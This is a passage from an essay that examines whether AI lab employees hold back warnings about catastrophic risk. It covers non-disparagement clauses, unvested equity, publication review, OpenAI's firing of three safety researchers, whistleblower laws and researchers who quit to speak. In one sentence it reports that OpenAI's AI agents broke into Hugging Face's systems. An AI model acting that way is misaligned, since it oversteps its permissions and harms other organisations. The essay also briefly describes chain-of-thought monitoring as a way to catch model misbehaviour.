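A confidentiality clause forbids a person to reveal certain facts, such as how a company trains its models. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based only on public facts. A departing researcher bound only by confidentiality could tell a newspaper that she thought the company reckless, as long as she gave away no secrets, but a non-disparagement clause would forbid her to say so.

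In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign an agreement that banned them for life from criticizing the company and forbade them to say that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke its terms, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned through their work. Staff had 60 days after leaving to sign, according to company documents that Vox published later that month.

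Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI that April and refused. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of AGI, and that he said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company freely. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), the stake was worth nearly $2 million.

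The day after Piper's first article, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that bore his signature and gave OpenAI similar powers. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the company had promised not to criticise them in return. Sayidali and colleagues credit the press coverage for these changes and say that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

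No one has shown that OpenAI ever carried out the threat, but it had no need to if people signed. Because the agreement also barred them from mentioning it, outsiders could misread former employees' silence. A reporter who called ten of them in 2023 and heard no complaints could reasonably have concluded that they had none. If she had known what they might have signed, she would have realized that the lack of complaints was weak evidence.

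Anthropic, like OpenAI, had non-disparagement agreements with some people. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this on the forum LessWrong, and said that some of the agreements had been unclear about whether signers could disclose them. He promised that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. Nobody seems to have accused Anthropic of threatening vested equity.

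That same month, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers sent a letter asking the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the company's earlier non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) reports that their complaint alleged OpenAI's severance and non-disclosure terms were illegal. US securities rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report possible violations to the SEC, so a contract can break the law by discouraging reports, even if nobody ever has a violation to report.

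### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In this open letter, as Sayidali and colleagues recount, they objected that sweeping secrecy terms kept them from speaking about their worries. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports that they wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns inside a company and in public without fear of retaliation. They asked AI companies to commit themselves to four things:

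- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested money
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation
- to let current and former staff voice these concerns publicly, provided that they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

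The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide for herself whether the other routes had failed. The signatories agreed that once an adequate anonymous route existed, people should use it first.

Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda, the only one still at Google DeepMind, gave his name, explaining at the time that he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about. Signing was therefore evidence that someone wanted the right to speak, but not necessarily that they were hiding a particular fear. The anonymity of the four OpenAI employees suggests that they feared their employer, which had withdrawn its exit terms only a couple of weeks earlier, but they may simply have disliked publicity.

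### A lifetime ban on criticising Google

The clause at Google DeepMind in Britain came to light on 21 October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a London research engineer, told the BBC she had resigned over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, she said she could not, in principle, criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit over military work earlier that month, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for disclosures that British whistleblowing law protects. Kirsch says he formally raised the clause in September and nothing changed.

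Liguori's interview prompted other British staff to check their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". Two spoke anonymously to the Washington Post. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* repeats the view of one of them that the public deserves to know about AI's harms and often has no other way of finding out.

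On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Four days later a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the post-employment part of the clause from the terms for new hires. Existing contracts did not change. The executive's promise offers some protection, but a later management could withdraw it, and the protesters want the certainty of an amended contract.

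Both resignations concerned military work, not catastrophic risk, and both people criticised Google despite the clause. But the staff who protested connected the clause with warnings about AI more generally, and one told the Post that the technology could have very large effects on humanity and democracy. Nobody has yet identified a specific warning about catastrophe that the clause prevented, though anyone it did silence would have had a reason not to say so.

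### Shares an employee has yet to earn

OpenAI's threat was unusual because it concerned equity that people had already earned. Many more employees risk losing equity they have not yet earned, because AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. Anyone who leaves or loses their job forfeits the unvested shares. This pressure doesn't require a contract clause about speech, so there may be no document that would expose it if leaked.

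Suppose Ruth's company grants her $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. After one year, $1.5 million has yet to vest. If she thinks that speaking bluntly about extinction carries a 2% chance of dismissal, the expected cost in shares alone is $30,000. In the simple model of when a person speaks, that raises her threshold even if her managers would never dismiss her, because the model uses only her own estimate of the chance.

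She could also lose money without anyone punishing her. If her warning led governments to restrict the most powerful models, her shares might fall in value. That gives her a financial reason to keep quiet, and perhaps to avoid concluding that a warning is necessary.

Vested wealth lowers a researcher's threshold for speaking out if the company can't take it back, so we should expect early employees to speak more freely than recent ones with the same worries.

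### Permission to publish or give interviews

Companies that do research usually review papers before staff publish them, and many require staff to get permission for interviews. The reviewers look for trade secrets, security problems and mistakes. When they object to a paper's conclusion or tone, they also put pressure on the opinions researchers express. This pressure affects the researchers whose statements outsiders are most likely to see.

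The blogger thezvi claims in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Palisade interviewed mostly former employees because the labs discourage current ones from speaking. He blames mainly cultural pressure, but also a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. He thinks this refutes the theory that warnings are marketing, since a company that wanted to spread fear would not restrain its own staff.

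His argument has some force, but a company might well want its chief executive to describe the danger in general terms as marketing and still discourage an engineer from describing it in detail. He also offers no document showing that any company refused permission.

Publication review is better documented for subjects other than catastrophic risk. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", and that in at least three cases it had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. This looks like pressure on opinion. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made publication harder, with a six-month wait for some generative AI papers it considered strategic. That is mainly what one would expect of a company that has stopped sharing its methods with competitors.

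If a company reviewer deletes a paragraph about extinction, readers cannot tell that it was ever there. Companies could reveal how often this happens by letting an outside auditor compare drafts with published versions and publish the result.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The three had argued inside the company for keeping its models' "chain of thought" readable. Researchers read this text, in which a model works through a problem before answering, to catch misbehaviour. Wang had also coined the term behind the Pacing the Frontier petition, which 394 OpenAI employees signed.

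The dispute grew out of two events that summer. In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate. Korbak was the main technical contact for the investigation. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the story.

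A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes the leak investigation that followed. Security staff called the three, among others, into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. By Balesni's account, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who was helping METR, as the suspected leaker. They found on the phones that some of the three had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

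Each of them gives a different account of the reason:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him he had used unsanctioned channels to talk to a third party. He had earlier written on X, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, that the complaint was about how he communicated with METR, that he got no details and that "talking to METR was my job".
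- Balesni says that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for companies to keep the chain of thought readable. He says he had permission to discuss it with him and had removed company secrets first.
- Wang says that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, she says, and she had asked for its removal nearly a year earlier. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once.

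In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the damage extends to the people who stayed. "If conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal", they write, everyone has to guess what is allowed. They ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and to keep its promise to embed independent assessors in the company.

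OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length. They said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that investigators had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They also said that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for doing so. They declined to give details because the company generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that Signal was not an approved app but that its use wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said that the company did not object to Wang's access to the email account in itself, which makes the case against Wang harder to understand.

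Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, finds the reasons weak and thinks they were probably pretexts, because they differed from person to person even though the meetings were held at the same time. I don't think the difference is strong evidence, since investigators who search three people's phones and accounts for one leak may well find a different breach in each case. The lack of detail is a better reason for doubt. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and OpenAI has not said publicly what the larger breach was.

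Both sides also have something to gain from their own version. A company would much rather be seen as dismissing employees for leaking than for warning about risks, and a safety researcher will find her next job more easily if people think she lost the last one over a principle. How OpenAI treated the other employees it questioned might help decide between the accounts. The company's explanation would look weaker if some of them had also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, and stronger if OpenAI had dismissed people outside the safety teams for the same conduct.

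### Why the reason and the effect can differ

Even if OpenAI is telling the whole truth, Ruth, if she worked there, would know only that three outspoken safety researchers had lost their jobs after talking to outsiders, and that they said they were never told which rule they broke. She might think there was a 70% chance that the company was being honest and a 30% chance that it dismisses people for pressing too hard on safety. With $1.5 million in shares at stake, that 30% could be enough to keep her quiet.

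A good-faith leak investigation is also likely to affect people like Korbak and Balesni most. Their work required regular contact with outside experts, so investigators would naturally start with them. Colleagues could reasonably conclude that such contact is risky, even if they don't believe anyone intended to punish it.

The argument that the dismissals would frighten staff is stronger than the evidence that they have. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and raise safety concerns. He may well be right, but he is reporting private conversations in support of his own case. OpenAI's leaders say that critical debates about safety happen there every day. An assessor inside the company could find out more by using an anonymous survey to ask staff whether they had held back a concern since 1 October, and comparing the answers with the number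 of concerns they had raised before then.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about what they called the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (2026) that they asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November.

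The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the two employees spoke up inside the company and were overruled, but outsiders did not hear about it at the time.

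The Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of the minority can't force a company to answer a letter, but committee chairs can issue subpoenas, and Casar's party will chair the House committees from January 2027.

The October dismissals also revived older disputes. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what the company thought they had leaked. Aschenbrenner says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 a senior safety executive lost her job at OpenAI within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had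 discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove this was retaliation. Her concerns were about children using a product, so the case bears on how freely OpenAI's staff can object in general, not on catastrophic risk.

### Fear of a blacklist

Only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, and people often move between them. A researcher who criticises one may therefore worry about her job prospects at all of them. Even without a blacklist, a manager with doubts about an applicant can call a friend at her last company. People with no company contract or shares can have the same fear, including doctoral students who hope to work at a laboratory.

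Movchan Agency, a communications firm, published a survey of AI workers about such fears in October 2026. Mousicos reports that 82% said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity or vesting.

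These numbers deserve little weight. A communications agency benefits from striking figures, and a percentage means little without knowing how many people took part and how the agency found them. The question is also so broad that a worker could truthfully say yes if she noticed a chatbot misquoting train times and didn't mention it because her manager was in a bad mood.

The answers about reasons may be slightly more useful, since they suggest that some people in the industry think about blacklists and shares before they speak, but they don't show whether a blacklist exists. METR hired Greenblatt after OpenAI had reportedly suspected him of leaking, so at least one organisation did not hold the suspicion against him. But METR audits the laboratories and doesn't compete with them, and a specialist in training very large models has few places to work outside the companies that build them.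 A study could test whether the fear is justified by taking people with similar experience who left the same laboratory in the same year, and comparing how soon rival laboratories hired those who had publicly criticised it and those who had not.

### Why employers keep secrets

AI companies have good reasons to restrict what staff disclose. Designing a leading model takes years and a great deal of money, and a competitor could copy parts of the design from a few pages of notes. Others may also be trying to steal it. Free Press Journal reports that police had arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms weeks before the dismissals. Some information about models is also dangerous in itself.

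Companies that welcome outside scrutiny also set limits on it. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them because of the high risk of leaks. OpenAI's research leaders said that their work required a high degree of trust. This is reasonable, because staff who expect their arguments to appear in the press will say less in meetings, and that loss of candour could do more harm than a confidentiality rule.

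These reasons justify secrecy about facts much better than they justify a ban on criticism. A researcher who says "I think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe" reveals nothing about a model's architecture. An insider's opinion can sometimes hint at a secret, for instance if a usually calm researcher becomes alarmed the week after seeing an unreleased model. But a company could deal with that by asking her to wait until the release, and would not need a lifetime ban on criticism.

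### What whistleblower law protects

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report violations of the law. An employee who discovers that her company is falsifying its accounts can invoke a statute that protects her. But if she thinks a model the company is training has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, there may be no law against training it, and the company could be free to dismiss her for objecting. The "Right to Warn" signatories complained about this gap in 2024, and lawmakers have since begun to narrow it.

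| Law | What a person can report | Whom she can tell | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company | In force since January 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, or failure to respond to a specific danger to public safety | Federal authorities, Congress, or people inside the company | Still a bill in November 2026 |
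| EU AI Act | Breaches of the act | The company or the authorities, and in some cases the public | Reporting channel open since November 2025 |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Information tending to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, or a danger to health or safety, among other things | The employer or a regulator, and the public under stricter conditions | In force |

California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, comes closest to covering the worry that researchers describe. Under the act, a catastrophic risk can be a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, which is far below the scale of mass death, but the danger has to be specific. A tester who found that a model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent could probably use the law, while someone with a general fear of future superintelligence could not. The act's special protection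 also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Ruth trains models, so she would probably have to rely on California's ordinary protection for people who report lawbreaking.

SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A company that gave vague or shifting reasons would find that difficult.

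Congress may replace parts of California's law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a package from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would move frontier safety rules from the states to the federal government, though none of its bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Wiblin reports that Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would also override most of the leading state AI laws, and has since promised to rewrite that part. California employees could lose protection if Congress removed the state's whistleblower terms without passing equivalent ones.

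Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would cover contractors as well as current and former employees. A report could concern a company's failure to deal with a specific danger, even if that danger were not illegal. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

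The European law covers only breaches of the AI Act, but the act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee could therefore report her company for skipping that work. When the European Commission opened its online reporting channel in November 2025, protection against retaliation was due to begin on 2 August 2026. That protection depends on the national laws of member states and may do little for a researcher in San Francisco.

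Under British law, a threat to health or safety is enough, even if the danger is legal, but the threat has to be "likely". In *Kraus v Penson*, a case about legal obligations, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. If tribunals read the safety provision the same way, Ruth's 10% would fall well short. She could answer that a 10% chance of death is itself a danger, so people are already at risk. I think her argument would be stronger, but she might not want to risk her career on it.

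Section 43J of the same act cancels any contract term to the extent that it prevents a protected disclosure. One Google DeepMind employee therefore doubted that the lifetime ban was enforceable, and concluded that its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". It may equally have been standard wording that nobody at Google had reconsidered. Section 43J does not cancel the rest of the clause. The clause might not bind a former employee who revealed that the company had ignored a dangerous test result, but it could still apply if she wrote that Google was moving too fast, because she would be stating an opinion and not disclosing information.

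Most of this protection covers people who take information to an authority or a manager. Korbak and Balesni lost their jobs after talking to outside safety researchers, who are neither, so SB 53's protection for reports would probably not have covered those conversations. It would not cover Ruth either if she told a conference audience that she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. A simple company policy allowing current staff to give their own risk estimates in public, without disclosing confidential information, could do more for them than any of these statutes.

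## Researchers who left companies to speak

Geoffrey Hinton says that Google offered to let him stay and say whatever he liked about the dangers of AI. He left anyway in May 2023, and later explained that people who take a company's money inevitably censor themselves. If he is right, researchers still feel some pressure to censor themselves even when their employer lets them speak freely.

A resignation is good evidence of self-censorship when a researcher says more after leaving than before, even though their beliefs haven't changed. Suppose Ruth resigns and tells a newspaper that she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. She was censoring herself if she had believed that for years and avoided the subject at work, but if her estimate was 1% until last month, she has changed her mind. Readers of the newspaper can't tell which happened, so the most useful evidence is whatever she said or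 wrote before she left.

### Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million (Fortune, 2023). *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), published in The New Yorker while Hinton worked at Google, describes a conference at which he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Hinton said he kept working on AI because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

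Hinton also told Bostrom that AI would arrive "no sooner than 2070". That matches how he described his earlier view when he left Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes him telling the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he obviously no longer thought so. People often misremember their old opinions, but someone recorded this one at the time. Hinton does not seem to have spent a decade at Google hiding a belief that superintelligence was near.

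In an interview from June 2025, transcribed by Singju Post, he says that he changed his mind over a "eureka month or two". ChatGPT had come out, and Google's PaLM had explained why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a test of real understanding. He was also trying to run language models on analog hardware to save energy, which made him notice an advantage of digital machines. Many copies of a digital network can each train on different data and then average their connection strengths, so every copy learns what the others learned. He estimates that a person conveys perhaps 100 bits in a sentence, while the copies exchange trillions of bits a second.

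The change came some months before he left. The Spectator's *'We may be history'* (2023) reports that on the day the news broke he said he had been unable to sleep for months. He had also seen systems like ChatGPT inside Google about a year before ChatGPT was released, so he may have begun to worry earlier than he remembers. If he was worried and held back, it was probably for a matter of months, and could hardly have been for more than a year and a half.

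In March 2023, while Geoffrey Hinton was still at Google, CBS News asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He answered, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes this alongside what he told MIT Technology Review about five weeks later, that machines would become much more intelligent than people. "How do we survive that?" he asked. MIT Sloan reports that he said at a conference that same week that he was "sounding the alarm".

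Comparing what he said at the start and end of those five weeks is the nearest we can get, in his case, to holding his beliefs constant, and he sounds much franker at the end. But "that's all I'll say" could mean that he was protecting Google or that he had no number to give. He had just joked that the chance was somewhere between zero and 100%. In June 2025, when he had no employer to protect, he told his interviewer that he didn't know what would happen, though on other occasions he has suggested 10% to 20%.

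### What Hinton said about his reasons

The New York Times reported on 1 May 2023 that Hinton had quit Google so that he could "freely speak out about the risks of A.I." (quoted in *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*). Hinton tweeted the same day that the article implied he had left to criticise Google, but that he had actually left to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He added that the company had "acted very responsibly". Truth or Fiction records that he later played down the disagreement, saying he had only been "correcting a nuance".

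This means he was not withholding a complaint about his employer. He even told the BBC, according to TechPowerUp, that his praise of Google would be more credible once he no longer worked there.

Two years later, in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he called the story of the honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth "a myth". He said he left because he was 75 and kept forgetting things when he programmed, and that he chose the date so he could speak freely at a particular meeting. His boss had suggested that he stay, work on safety and say what he liked, but it "just didn't feel right". In the June interview he said that people who work for a big company don't feel right saying things that will damage it, even if they could get away with it.

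He emphasizes retirement more in his 2025 accounts than in his 2023 ones, but he mentions a limit on his speech in both. The limit was unusual because nobody threatened him, and he expected any harm to fall on Google, which he liked. In Messina's terms, this is closer to self-restraint than to self-censorship because he didn't fear personal consequences, though it still counts as self-censorship in the broader sense. His case is good evidence that he expected to hold back if he stayed, but much weaker evidence that he had long been hiding a belief.

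### What others said before and after leaving

| Person | Before leaving | Stated reason | Afterwards | Constraint named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | Said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity | Age, and freedom to discuss the dangers | Called AI an existential threat | Reluctance to harm the company that paid him |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Wrote publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction | Long disagreement with leaders over priorities | Said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | None on speech |
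| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Published on AI policy, and told executives and the board what was missing | Freedom to publish, independence, and a sense that he had done much of what he came to do | Accused OpenAI of rewriting its own history | Limits on publishing |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI, November 2024 | Co-wrote research and company posts on safety | None stated explicitly | Said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI | None on speech |
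| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Led research on safeguards against misuse | The difficulty of acting on one's values | Planned to become "invisible" for a while | Pressure to set aside what matters most |

Leike was open about his fear of catastrophe before he left OpenAI. He and the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever ran its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. When they announced the team in July 2023, they wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. On leaving, Leike also criticized OpenAI. Editor & Publisher quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. Outsiders had not known that he was losing this argument. He ended by urging the remaining staff to change the company's culture (Fortune, 2024), so he evidently thought they could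 still have some influence from inside.

Of these researchers, Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on how ready the company and the world were for AGI, most clearly identifies what constrained him. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he says that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He considers some limits reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's rules, but says the limits had "become too much" for him. Fortune (2024) compared his trouble with that of Helen Toner, a former board member whom Sam Altman had rebuked for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

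In the same farewell post, Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory is ready for AGI, and that the world isn't either. He published it two days before his last day, which shows that a senior employee could say this much while still on the payroll. He thanked Altman among those who commented on earlier drafts, and added that the claim would not be controversial among OpenAI's leaders. If so, the view was closer to an open secret than to pluralistic ignorance, at least at the top of the company. However, being unready for AGI is a broader and milder complaint than expecting a catastrophe.

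Brundage gives another reason that has little to do with fear. He thought policymakers needed to act faster, and people often dismiss such claims as hype when they come from the industry. Hinton similarly said that his praise of Google would be more credible if he didn't work there. In the simple model of when a person speaks, leaving can therefore raise the benefit of speaking as well as lower the risk. A researcher who says much more after resigning may have felt safe speaking before but doubted that people would believe her.

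Adler's strong public statement about AI risk is hard to interpret without an earlier one to compare it with. He worked on safety at OpenAI for four years and left in mid-November 2024, but didn't announce it until late January 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him as calling the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and wondering whether humanity would last long enough for him to need his retirement savings. NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* gives this fear as his reason for leaving, though the posts it quotes don't make that link. His earlier publications dealt with particular technical and policy problems, where readers wouldn't expect him to express personal fear. He may have felt the same for years, or he may have become more worried that January, when a powerful model from the Chinese company DeepSeek prompted widespread talk of a race.

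Sharma seems to have left Anthropic in order to say less. His letter warned that "the world is in peril", but Tech Digest's *AI researchers quit, warning that 'world is in peril'* (2026) reports that he meant several connected crises and planned to take a degree in poetry. He wrote that Anthropic's staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". That could include pressure to keep quiet, but he didn't say so. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. The same article groups him with Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI that week. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* explains that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT, but anyone who counts departures from headlines will take her for another researcher frightened of catastrophe.

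### Leavers without complaints and critics who stayed

Many people leave without reporting any pressure. When Sutskever left OpenAI in the same week as Leike, he wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* nevertheless lists him among those who resigned over how the company handled safety research. He may have meant what he wrote, or he may have kept a quarrel private out of politeness or caution. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left a few weeks after him because she could no longer see a place for her work at OpenAI. She thanked the company for supporting research that others neglected.

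Others have warned of catastrophe and kept their jobs. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the New York Times in February 2026 that he expected something to go wrong with some company's AI system and hoped it wouldn't be Anthropic's. That September, important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning Coxon gave on resigning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that the company had no plan for dealing with superintelligence.

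These examples show that researchers can talk about extinction without resigning first. They are weaker evidence about ordinary staff. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is unlikely to get into trouble there for speaking, and an Anthropic employee who says that AI is dangerous is repeating what the company has said for years. Saying the same thing at a company whose leaders scoff at it would take more courage.

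### Why before and after are hard to compare

Researchers who leave a company are not typical of their former colleagues. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 200 of them very worried about catastrophe. If 10% of the worried researchers and 2% of the others leave in a year, 20 worried researchers and 16 others will go. Worried researchers would then make up 56% of the leavers but only 20% of the original staff. Journalists would probably hear from the worried leavers and not from the 16 who left for reasons such as pay, so the share of staff who are worried would appear even larger than 56%.

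Someone who has just lost a long argument with management may describe the company more harshly than she would have a year earlier, and perhaps more harshly than she would a year later. Brundage's departure from OpenAI also coincided with the end of his team, which Obsolete's *End of an Era* found in the middle of his announcement. This makes it hard to separate what he wanted to say from OpenAI's reorganisation of his job.

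A departing researcher's next job can bring new reasons to speak or keep quiet. Eleven days after criticising OpenAI, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic, a rival that advertises its concern for safety. His criticism may have been entirely sincere, but it would not have hurt him there. OpenAI offered Brundage money and early access to its models for his next project, and said it would not review his work before publication. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because he thought the offer might compromise his independence or appear to.

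Researchers who leave can also keep holding back. They still have to protect trade secrets, and some still own shares in the company, so their later statements may understate what they think. They also know less over time. For example, Brundage expected to lose access to some information about the newest models, so a warning he gave two years later would rest partly on publicly available material.

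A resignation attracts reporters. An engineer whom nobody has asked about extinction may get many calls in the week she quits. If she answers honestly, she goes from saying nothing about it in public to saying a great deal, even though she would have given the same answers earlier if asked.

Comparing researchers who left with similar colleagues who stayed would help separate the effect of leaving from the effect of the news. Suppose that over a year the average public estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 5% to 20% among leavers and from 5% to 15% among comparable stayers. News could then explain about 10 of the leavers' 15 percentage points, leaving 5 for everything else, including any new freedom to speak. Estimating how much of that 5 came from freedom to speak would require knowing what the leavers privately believed before they left, for example from an anonymous survey inside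 the company. No such comparison seems to exist for any AI laboratory.

### From a few leavers to the rest of the field

Of the five people in the table, only Hinton and Brundage named a limit on what they could say or publish. Neither said he had been threatened or had hidden a belief in catastrophe for years. Leike and Brundage had written about the dangers of AI while they worked at OpenAI. The departures therefore support only the claim that some senior researchers softened or postponed what they said because of where they worked. They don't show how common this is.

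Some researchers who left have made broader claims about those who stayed. Hinton told One Decision that many people in big companies understand the risks but play them down in public, and Coxon has said something similar about senior researchers and executives. Both had worked alongside such people, so their claims are some evidence. But neither gave a number, and Hinton had left Google two years earlier.

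Hinton felt constrained at Google despite his money, his prizes and an explicit offer of free speech. He held back because he worried about damaging the company, which he could have done with a single interview, and not because he was afraid. A junior engineer may have much more to lose, and she is probably more afraid for her job and her shares. But she may have much less reason to feel disloyal, because hardly anybody would notice her remarks. Hinton's case therefore doesn't show that she would feel more constrained overall.

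## The public warnings of 2023 to 2026

Researchers can also speak out without leaving their jobs, and doing so together is less risky. In May 2023 Hinton, who had just left Google, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* alongside Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war.

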